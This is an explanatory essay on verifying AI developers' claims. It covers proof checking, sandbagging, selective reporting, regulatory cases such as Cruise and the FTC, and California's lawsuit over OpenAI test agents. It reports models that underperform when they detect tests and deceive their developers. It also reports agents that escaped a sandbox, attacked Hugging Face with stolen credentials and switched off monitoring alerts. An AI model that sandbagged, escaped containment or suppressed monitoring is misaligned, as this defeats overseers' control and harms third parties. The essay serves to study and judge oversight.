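# Verifying claims about AI systems when developers have incentives to mislead

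## What does it take to verify a developer's claim about an AI system?

Verifying an AI developer's claim means finding out, from outside the company, whether the claim is true. A claim is any statement by a developer about its system or its own conduct that could turn out to be false, such as "the model cannot help build a weapon". An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to rely on such a claim, such as a regulator, customer, insurer, investor or company board. The developer nearly always knows more than the overseer because it chose the training data, ran most of the tests, and holds the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves). It also usually benefits when outsiders think well of the system.

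Some claims are still easy to check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, largely the work of a model it had not released. Many came with files in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a file. Someone who distrusts OpenAI completely can download a file and run the checker to see whether the proof is valid. No such file could settle the claim that a model is safe to deploy.

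Even in the easy case, a Lean check can establish a theorem without showing that the published proof is correct, because Lean checks only the formal version of a proof, which may differ from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the right answer is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT repaired the mistake and returned a proof that passed the checker. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a prize question about the equations of fluid motion. In one place, OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper asserts.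 Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Formal checking can verify some claims outside mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, gives the example of proving that a set of security policies is consistent. But a checker needs an exact statement, and "safe" has no exact meaning. What it means depends on who uses the model, what tools the model can access and what safeguards are in place. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that risk comes from the combination of a company's software, hardware and management practices, and that harm can occur even if a model is never released outside the company. They also note that a sound conclusion may become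 misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

So overseers have to work with other kinds of evidence. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Verification is broader. It means establishing whether a given claim is true, which often takes more than tests. For example, finding out who paid for a benchmark means reading contracts. An audit is an independent examination of a company's claims, systems and practices, using evidence the public does not have. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits because public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

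### Five kinds of claim

The evidence needed to verify a developer's claim depends on the kind of claim. Five kinds cover most of what overseers need to know: what the system can do, what it will not do, how the developer built and tested it, whether the deployed system is the one that was tested, and what has gone wrong.

A claim that a system can do something is the easiest to verify, since one properly witnessed success is enough. Verifying a score takes more work, because the overseer needs questions the model has not seen before, a known number of attempts and a marker with no stake in the outcome. Claims that a system cannot do something are harder still. If a tester tries to get weapons advice from a model and fails, the failure shows only that this tester did not get any with these prompts in this much time. More effort by the tester makes the failure stronger evidence, but it counts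 only if the model was performing as well as it could. Deliberate underperformance on a test, whether by the model or arranged by its developer, is called sandbagging.

A model may also decline to do something it is able to do. When a developer claims that a model will not do something, testers can check only a sample of its behaviour. Even if ten thousand replies are harmless, one of the next ten thousand may be harmful, and a malicious user will try to elicit it. Useful evidence includes attacks by outsiders who want to succeed, monitoring of real use, and study of the model's internals, which depends on how much access the developer grants. This evidence can refute the claim with a single counterexample, but it cannot prove the claim true.

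A finished product may show little of how the developer built and tested it. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that a single AI agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of the October manuscripts, and that OpenAI put the average effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The Lean files could look the same if the model had needed a thousand prompts, or if a mathematician had supplied the key idea. Checking the claim would require the prompts, logs and computing records, or enough access to the model to repeat the work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that OpenAI published neither the prompts nor the model's name. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported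 that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted was urging AI companies to disclose both.

Verifying a claim also requires checking whether the company tested the same system it sells. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 model did worse than the preview it had tested earlier. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because developers keep adjusting their models up to release and afterwards. An overseer could compare digital fingerprints of the tested and released models' weights, but would also have to compare the hidden instructions, the filters and the computing budget for each answer. Another way to check is to repeat some of the tests on the live product without notice.

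When developers report on what has gone wrong, they often claim that nothing has. Outsiders can track corrections to OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts. The company promised to record corrections as new versions and to leave the old ones public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch, in *'Give this paper a good review'*, traced all three withdrawals to one sign error and counted 14 other manuscripts that OpenAI had revised. A company's record of security breaches or dangerous outputs has no such public version history. An overseer who wants to check it needs the incident log, but an empty log may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody was looking. The overseer therefore also needs the raw monitoring data behind the log and employees who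 can speak without losing their jobs.

### From optimism to lying

A false claim can be an honest mistake or a fraud, depending on what its author knew. The mildest cases come from optimism, as in a claim about GPT-5 that carelessness explains better than deceit does. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the researchers admitted the error and most of the posts disappeared.

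Claims of novelty raise the same problem, and proof checkers don't test them. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, it said there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of the results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that the announcement seemed to overlook earlier work.

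Selective reporting is the practice of publishing true results while leaving out the unfavourable ones. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems its model had tried and failed before the ten successes. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether the model solves most hard problems or only a few of very many. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told reporters that OpenAI should also publish the unsolved ones, since that is how open science works. Selection does no harm when the reader knows about it. For example, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that some of the proofs were the best of a few attempts, picked by human judgment.

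Gaming a test goes further, because the score is real but the test no longer measures what the reader thinks it does. The developer may have trained the model on the questions or built it to behave better when tested. A false statement is one that the company knows to be untrue when it makes it. Showing this takes evidence of what people inside the company knew, such as an email or a witness, so many accusations of lying are never proven.

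A developer can also prevent outsiders from checking a claim by withholding the evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI said that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them. Proofs followed in October. Later that month the company announced that its model had proved the existence half of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee has said it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That may be a good reason to wait, but until the proof is released, outsiders cannot tell whether the claim is true, and it is sensible to give it little weight either way.

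### When the model misleads the developer

A developer may not know the truth about its own system, although all of this assumes that it does. *Position* (Duan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI systems that deceive the people who build them. It defines deception by its effect, as behaviour that systematically induces false beliefs in ways that serve some outcome other than truth-telling. On this definition, a model can deceive without having intentions or anything like a mind, because the behaviour may just be a habit that training happened to reward.

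Suppose that a model can give real help with a cyberattack, but it detects signs that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and does badly on the dangerous tasks. The developer believes the low score and tells a regulator that the model lacks the skill, so it makes a false claim honestly. The error then spreads because, as Duan and colleagues point out, most regulators, business customers and users depend heavily on what the developer discloses. Experiments have produced this kind of behaviour under particular conditions. Researchers still disagree about whether current systems are goal-directed enough to do it strategically, but Duan and colleagues say their argument does not depend on the answer, since the developer ends up with false beliefs either way.

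An overseer has to check both whether a developer is sincere and whether its claim is true, and the two checks require different tools. Fines, whistleblowers and seized emails work against a company that hides what it knows, but they don't help when nobody in the company knows the relevant fact. Discovering such a fact requires tests that the model cannot recognise as tests, or methods that examine its internals instead of its answers.

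### Why mislead, and why not

Private knowledge gives a developer the opportunity to mislead, and competition provides much of the motive. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have turned hard mathematics into marketing for their best models. OpenAI says it ran its own model on the prize problems, at a cost of millions of dollars in computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Investors are another audience. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) observes that such results support the idea that human-level AI is near, which could help OpenAI before a planned stock market launch at a valuation of up to US$1.4 trillion. These incentives make a company's confidence weak evidence for its claims, though they don't show that any particular claim is false.

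The risk of being caught is the usual reason given for trusting a developer's claim, but it may not deter lying in a market that one firm will eventually own. OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's money. In January 2025, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he thought the score was legitimate and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie about internal results, though Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer replied in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that this reasoning belongs to science, where exposure ends a career. He argued that in such a market, a lie has to last only until the firm's lead is unbeatable. Even certain exposure is then no deterrent, because customers who want to shun the liar have no other firm to switch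 to.

Romer's argument holds if the market ends with one winner and if lying helps decide which company wins. Neither is certain in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were still fierce rivals in late 2026, so a customer who felt cheated by one could switch to the other. But a company only has to expect to win for the argument to apply, and a company that hopes to make trillions of dollars may well expect to. Romer's accusations about OpenAI's conduct over FrontierMath are separate from this argument and are his own view.

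Reputation, liability and the need for repeat business counter these motives. A business that uses a model every day soon finds out whether it writes working code, and will not renew the contract if it does not. A false statement to investors or buyers can bring lawsuits. Damage to reputation can also come quickly, as when Bloom immediately corrected the Erdős claim. But he could do so because he knew the problems and could see what GPT-5 had found. Customers cannot check in the same way for a rare failure, or for a dangerous ability that few of them would ever try to use. These incentives to be honest are therefore strongest for claims about everyday capability, and weakest for claims about what a model will not do and what has gone wrong inside the company.

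When outsiders can't check developers' claims, an honest developer also loses, because it can't show that it differs from a careless rival. That worry lay behind the 2020 report in which Miles Brundage and colleagues set out the idea of "verifiable claims". OpenAI, which contributed to the report, explained in its summary that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company's systems reflect its published principles, and that this could encourage competitors to cut corners. The report considers questions from a developer who wants to verify that competitors will follow best practices, a user with sensitive documents to translate, and a regulator tracing the cause of a self-driving car accident. It proposes ten mechanisms. Four concern institutions: third-party auditing, organised attempts to find flaws, bounties for finding bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents. Three concern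 software, including audit trails and research into how models work inside, and three concern hardware. One of the hardware proposals is government funding for academic computing, on the grounds that researchers need their own computing power to verify industry's claims.

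## Have AI developers misled the people who judge their systems?

At least one AI developer, General Motors' former robotaxi company Cruise, has admitted giving a regulator a false report. The proof against other developers is weaker. Several firms settled with state or federal authorities over accuracy claims without admitting they broke the law, and US prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app with fraud. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tested its models, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

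### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They did not mention it when they met regulators that day, and Cruise's written crash report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, left it out.

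California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which had licensed the cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October, ten days after the meeting. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise objected that it had played the whole video at the meeting.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had planned to play the video instead of describing what it showed, and that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. More than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive.

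Federal prosecutors got Cruise to admit in November 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms. NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Regulators had learned the missing fact in less than two weeks, but getting Cruise to admit that the report was false took 13 months.

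Cruise left out the worst part of the crash, though it did not invent anything. In an advertisement, that would count as selective reporting. But the reader of a legally required crash report is entitled to assume that nothing so important is missing, so the omission made the report false.

### Settlements over accuracy, and a fraud charge

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a system that summarises patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the system makes up something that could harm a patient) of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated, concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years, whenever it advertises such a figure, it will explain what the figure means and how it was calculated.

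The settlement did not establish the true error rate, which is hard to measure when errors are supposed to be so rare. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can say with 95% confidence only that the severe error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, and every reviewer would have to be able to recognise one. A hospital could have learned a lot about the claim, without access to the model, by asking Pieces how many summaries it had reviewed and who reviewed them.

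The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has brought similar cases. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. The FTC also said the model behind the tool had been trained only to classify academic writing. It finalized its order against Workado in August 2025.

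In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of making deceptive claims about its software. IntelliVision had claimed that the software had no gender or racial bias and that it had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the training images came from about 100,000 people, and the company had made altered copies of those images to get more. The FTC also said that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim of zero bias. Under US advertising law, a company deceives customers if it makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis, even if nobody shows that the claim is false or that the company knew it was. The FTC made its order final in January 2025.

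Evolv sold AI-based security scanners to schools and claimed they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners and stabbed another student with it. The FTC said that after officials turned up the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. Two years after the stabbing, Evolv agreed to an order that barred it from misrepresenting what its scanners could do and let some schools cancel their contracts. None of the three companies admitted breaking the law, so the orders are good evidence that they advertised more than they could support, but not that anyone lied.

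Federal prosecutors in New York allege that Albert Saniger lied to investors about Nate, his app that was supposed to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap. Saniger raised more than $40 million from investors, telling them that AI did the work. In an indictment unsealed in April 2025, prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. They said that the app completed effectively no purchases automatically, and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines were filling in the forms by hand. They also said that Saniger hid this from investors and most of his employees. The technology news site The Information had reported on the manual work in 2022, nearly three years before the charges. No court had tested the charges when prosecutors announced them.

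If the allegations are true, an investor could not have discovered the deception by using the app, because the purchases went through. To check Nate's claim about how the system worked, an investor would have had to inspect the payroll or watch the orders being processed.

### California's case against OpenAI

The most serious accusation against a leading AI developer concerns a claim about its own conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the outside world. City & State PA (2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered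 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI announced the breach on 21 July.

The models were running as agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, reports California's allegation that around 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They allegedly took some 17,600 hostile actions in about two and a half days.

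On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while it experiments on them, and in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. The complaint also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

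That last point is the strongest evidence that the assurances were wrong, because a company with constant oversight of its tests should not need the victim to tell it that hundreds of its agents have spent two days attacking another company. How badly this damages OpenAI depends on the exact wording of its promises and on which tests they covered. Headwaters Wire reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. The framework contains the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, so a court can compare them with what OpenAI did.

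It is harder to tell whether OpenAI knew that its assurances were wrong. The state's phrase leaves open whether employees ignored the warning signs or missed them. If they ignored the signs, the company had reason to know that its tests were not under control, but if they missed them, it may have believed what it told the public. California may be able to win the case without proving that anyone at OpenAI lied, because its unfair competition law treats a statement as fraudulent if the public is likely to be deceived, whatever the speaker intended.

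### "At least 80" incidents

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a swarm that broke into another company could both count as losing control. Without a description of each incident, it is hard to judge from the total how serious they were.

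Some of the incidents the state describes are serious. The California Attorney General's Office says that agents attacked databases of code that many applications depend on, and that a swarm of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In early October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This weakens any claim that OpenAI's monitoring was reliable, although outsiders know about the problem because OpenAI published it.

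Officials can be careless with facts too. In August, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI had only been testing it. The difference matters when judging the company's conduct, because the breach was a failure to contain a model rather than a decision to sell a dangerous one.

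### The dispute over the subpoenas

California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued less than seven weeks later. By then, the state says, it had received "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports the attorney general's view that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

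OpenAI rejects this account. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* reports that the company told the BBC it had been open with the attorney general's office and had answered its requests. When the subpoena arrived, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company would provide information about the incident and its response, and that it had notified the affected organisations and published its findings.

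The two sides may partly be describing the same documents. A company can answer every letter it receives and still withhold the incident records an investigator most wants. It may also have lawful reasons to redact, such as protecting a third party with an unfixed security flaw. A judge can settle the matter by comparing each request in the subpoena with what OpenAI handed over. Because the public can't make that comparison, the obstruction charge deserves less confidence for now than the facts of the breach, which OpenAI itself announced.

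### OpenAI's reply

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Pusateri responded mainly that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI companies had found. TRT Haber notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed attacks by their own models. If several companies failed to contain their agents, OpenAI's failure is weaker evidence of the reckless culture that Bonta blames. But if every laboratory knows about the problem, promises of secure testing are also harder to justify. The conduct of OpenAI's rivals can't show whether OpenAI described its own tests accurately.

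The company also points to what it has done since July. Pusateri told Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. It had called the attack a "warning shot" in its statements. These steps make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to bury the story, which is relevant to the charge of obstruction. They have less bearing on the central charge, which concerns what OpenAI said about its testing before the attack.

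The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. IBTimes UK stresses that the case is still at the allegation stage.

Other states accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public about ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general alleges that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. At least eight states have sued over harm to children and adults who used the chatbot. OpenAI says it built in protections for children and will keep improving them. If the alleged warnings come out in the Florida case, outsiders could learn what the company knew, which they have no other way to find out.

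### A late disclosure and a disputed discovery

OpenAI was slow to tell Australia that OpenAI agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the Californian complaint, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, the month before the Hugging Face attack.

To judge whether a delay like this was concealment, an overseer needs to know when the access happened, when OpenAI discovered it and when it told the Australian government. If most of the time passed before the discovery, the company's monitoring failed, but if most of it passed afterwards, the company was withholding something the government needed to know. The date of discovery is in OpenAI's logs and internal messages, so Australia would have to see those, or trust OpenAI's account of them, to find out which happened.

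Anthropic's disputed claim is about credit for a discovery. Reuters reported on 23 September 2026 that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. "Helped" could mean anything from finding the system to tidying up a nearly finished analysis, and Anthropic may not have known how much of the answer a user had supplied. The Copenhagen group's account still matters to anyone who took the announcement as a measure of what Claude can do alone. Comparing the conversations with Claude to the group's earlier notes would show who contributed what. Without those records, this is a dispute about credit, not an established case of deception. It resembles the claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems,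 where the model had found existing solutions, but in that case OpenAI's researchers admitted their error.

### Why most of the documented cases involve smaller firms

Apart from Cruise, the companies that authorities have caught making false or unsupported claims are mostly small. This does not show that large developers are more honest, because the number of known cases depends on how likely companies are to be caught as well as on how often they mislead people. Suppose ten small firms and ten large ones have all made a false claim. If investigators catch half of the small firms but only one in twenty of the large ones, they will on average find five cases among the small firms and fewer than one among the large ones.

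Such a gap could arise partly because some claims are easier to check than others. Anyone with text of known origin could test the accuracy of Workado's AI-text detector, and Evolv's scanner failed in front of witnesses. Outsiders have much less evidence for checking the most important claims about a frontier model, such as how its developer tests it and what has gone wrong inside the company. Large companies can also afford long legal fights. But they face more scrutiny from journalists, regulators and rivals, and they have more to lose from a proven lie, so some of the gap may reflect better behaviour. The public record contains only detected cases, so it can't be used to separate these explanations. Estimates of undetected fraud in other industries give some idea of how many cases it might miss.

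The record also leaves out most claims that are misleading but not false. Regulators seldom bring a case over a benchmark score that is real but flattering, or over a list of successes that omits the failures, although either can mislead a customer as badly as a false number.

Several of these cases came to light because someone outside the company held part of the evidence. Another agency told California's licensing department about the dragging, and Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack. An overseer checking a developer's claim can start by asking who else would have seen evidence if the claim were false, though much of what happens inside an AI company is visible only to its employees.

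## Why can a flawed system look successful for years before it fails?

A flawed system can look successful for years if its failures are rare, if it earns steady gains by running a small risk of disaster, if its apparent success brings in money that hides the flaw, or if it fails only in conditions that nobody has tested. In all four cases, the record of success may be accurate, but people conclude too much from it.

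### Rare failures

The figure of 300,000 summaries for checking Pieces Technologies' claim comes from a result known as the rule of three. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance equal to 5%:

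(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a product would fail 30,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

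Rare failures can also take years to appear. If a product fails once in a million uses and customers use it 1,000 times a day, the first failure will take about 1,000 days on average. If use grows to 10 million times a day, the product will fail about ten times a day. The failure rate per use is the same, but a long, successful trial with a few customers didn't reveal it.

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, they resemble real use, and the reader sees all the results. A developer that picks the tests can break any of these assumptions. If its 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, which would raise the bound from 0.3% to about 6%. The bound also applies only to the kind of use the tests sampled, so it doesn't cover customers who ask harder questions or hold longer conversations.

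Selective reporting can make the bound worthless. A system that fails 0.3% of the time will pass a batch of 1,000 tests only 5% of the time. But if the developer runs 20 batches, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean batch, which it can truthfully publish. An honest developer can mislead itself in a similar way by fixing each failure a set of tests reveals and rerunning the same tests. A clean result then shows that the known failures are gone, but it's weak evidence about unknown ones.

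### Hidden tail risk

Some strategies make money in most years but carry a small chance of ruin. Suppose a fund manager secretly uses a strategy with a 5% chance of ruin each year. The fund has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten years.

Suppose that 20% of managers use this strategy and that honest managers never fail. Out of 1,000 managers, 200 are hiding the risk, and about 120 of them will survive ten years, along with all 800 honest managers. An investor who picks a manager with ten clean years therefore has a 120/920 chance, or 13%, of picking one who is hiding the risk. Ten clean years lower the chance only from 20% to 13%, and it would take 63 clean years to bring it below 1%.

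A good record can even be a reason for more suspicion. If the hidden strategy pays so well that only half of the honest managers can match its returns, an investor who considers only managers with such returns is choosing among 120 concealers and 400 honest managers. The chance of picking a concealer is then 23%, higher than if the investor had chosen at random from all the managers.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, argued that standard risk measures miss many of the dangers in hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often keep their trades secret. His example was an imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that sold put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put option pays its owner if the index falls below a set level, so selling one is like selling insurance against a crash. Foster and Young (2007) explain in *The Hedge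 Fund Game* that the options lasted one to three months and paid out only if the index fell by more than about 7%. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the strategy would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999 without a losing year, while holding the index would have produced $367 million. The 1990s happened not to include a crash bad enough to ruin the fund.

Foster and Young then proved that a manager with no skill can imitate the returns of any skilled manager, without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. Suppose the skilled manager beats safe government bonds by 10% every year. An imitator with $100 million sells options that will cost the fund $110 million if the market falls below a certain level, and sets the level so that buyers pay $10 million for them. The fund now has $110 million, exactly enough to cover the payout. If the market stays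 above the level, the options expire and the fund has gained 10%, but if the market falls below it, the fund loses everything.

Buyers pay the imitator $10 million for a chance at $110 million, so at fair prices the chance of a payout is at most one in eleven. The imitator therefore has at least a 10 in 11 chance of surviving each year, and at least a 38.6% chance of surviving ten years. Until the crash, investors who see only the returns cannot tell the imitator from the skilled manager.

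The imitator also makes a lot of money. Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the profits above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that on a $100 million fund, with bonds paying 5%, the imitator can expect to earn over $40 million in ten years. The skilled manager would earn over $80 million.

Investors might try to drive out imitators by paying managers differently. They could hold back the bonus until the end of the ten years, but by then the bonus on a surviving fund is so large that the imitator still expects $43.3 million. They could pay bonuses only when the fund passes its previous peak, but the imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Making managers invest their own money in the fund does not help either, because the ratio of the imitator's earnings to the skilled manager's stays the same.

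If managers must put up a deposit that they lose if the fund collapses, a deposit big enough to deter the imitator will also deter the skilled manager. With a $10 million deposit, the imitator has a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit and a 38.6% chance of collecting a fee, so he breaks even if the fee is $15.9 million. The skilled manager never loses the deposit, but he could have turned that $10 million into $25.9 million by investing it himself, so he also needs a fee of $15.9 million. This example ignores the interest that bonds would pay on the deposit and assumes that the imitator cares only about his average earnings, not about risk.

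In the final version of their paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones by their returns alone. Delaying bonuses, or taking them back after a loss, does not solve the problem unless managers also reveal their positions and strategies. Pay can still influence managers who can choose between strategies. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) models long-term contracts that deter managers from taking hidden tail risk.

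These results show what imitators could do, but not how many real managers do it. Foster and Young cite 2004 research that found the returns of many hedge funds resembled those from selling put options, but they warn that this does not prove the managers intended it. An imitator may sincerely believe that he has outsmarted the market, but his investors lose their money whether he does or not.

An AI developer can build a similar record by neglecting a safeguard against a rare accident. The developer saves money, and in every year without the accident it looks faster and cheaper than its careful rivals.

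### Success that pays for concealment

In a Ponzi scheme, the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones and pretends the payments are profits. Suppose an operator promises 10% a year and invests nothing. New investors put in $100 million at the start of each year. At the end of the year, the operator adds 10% to the balance on every investor's statement, and investors withdraw 5% of the new balance. Even if the operator takes nothing for himself, the gap between the balances on the statements and the cash he holds keeps growing. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

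| Year | New deposits | Withdrawals | Cash at year end | Balances on statements | Missing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 95 | 105 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 412 | 572 | 159 |
| 10 | 100 | 68 | 653 | 1,284 | 631 |

After ten years, almost half of the money on the statements does not exist. But the operator has more cash than ever, because new deposits still exceed withdrawals. Any investor who tests the scheme by asking for money back will get it.

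Suppose a recession comes in year 11. Nobody makes new deposits, and investors ask for half of their balances, or $706 million. The operator has only $653 million, so the scheme collapses. If deposits and withdrawals had continued as before, the scheme would have survived until year 25, and more than $4 billion would have been missing by then. The collapse came when withdrawals rose, although the fraud had been growing all along.

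The scheme's cash also helps to hide it, because investors who get paid on time have a reason to stay and to recommend the scheme to friends. The operator can also buy silence. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, note that Bernard Madoff paid employees lavishly to keep quiet about his fraud. They also describe how the Japanese company Olympus hid a $730 million loss for 20 years, using accounting tricks and bad acquisitions that cost another $300 million.

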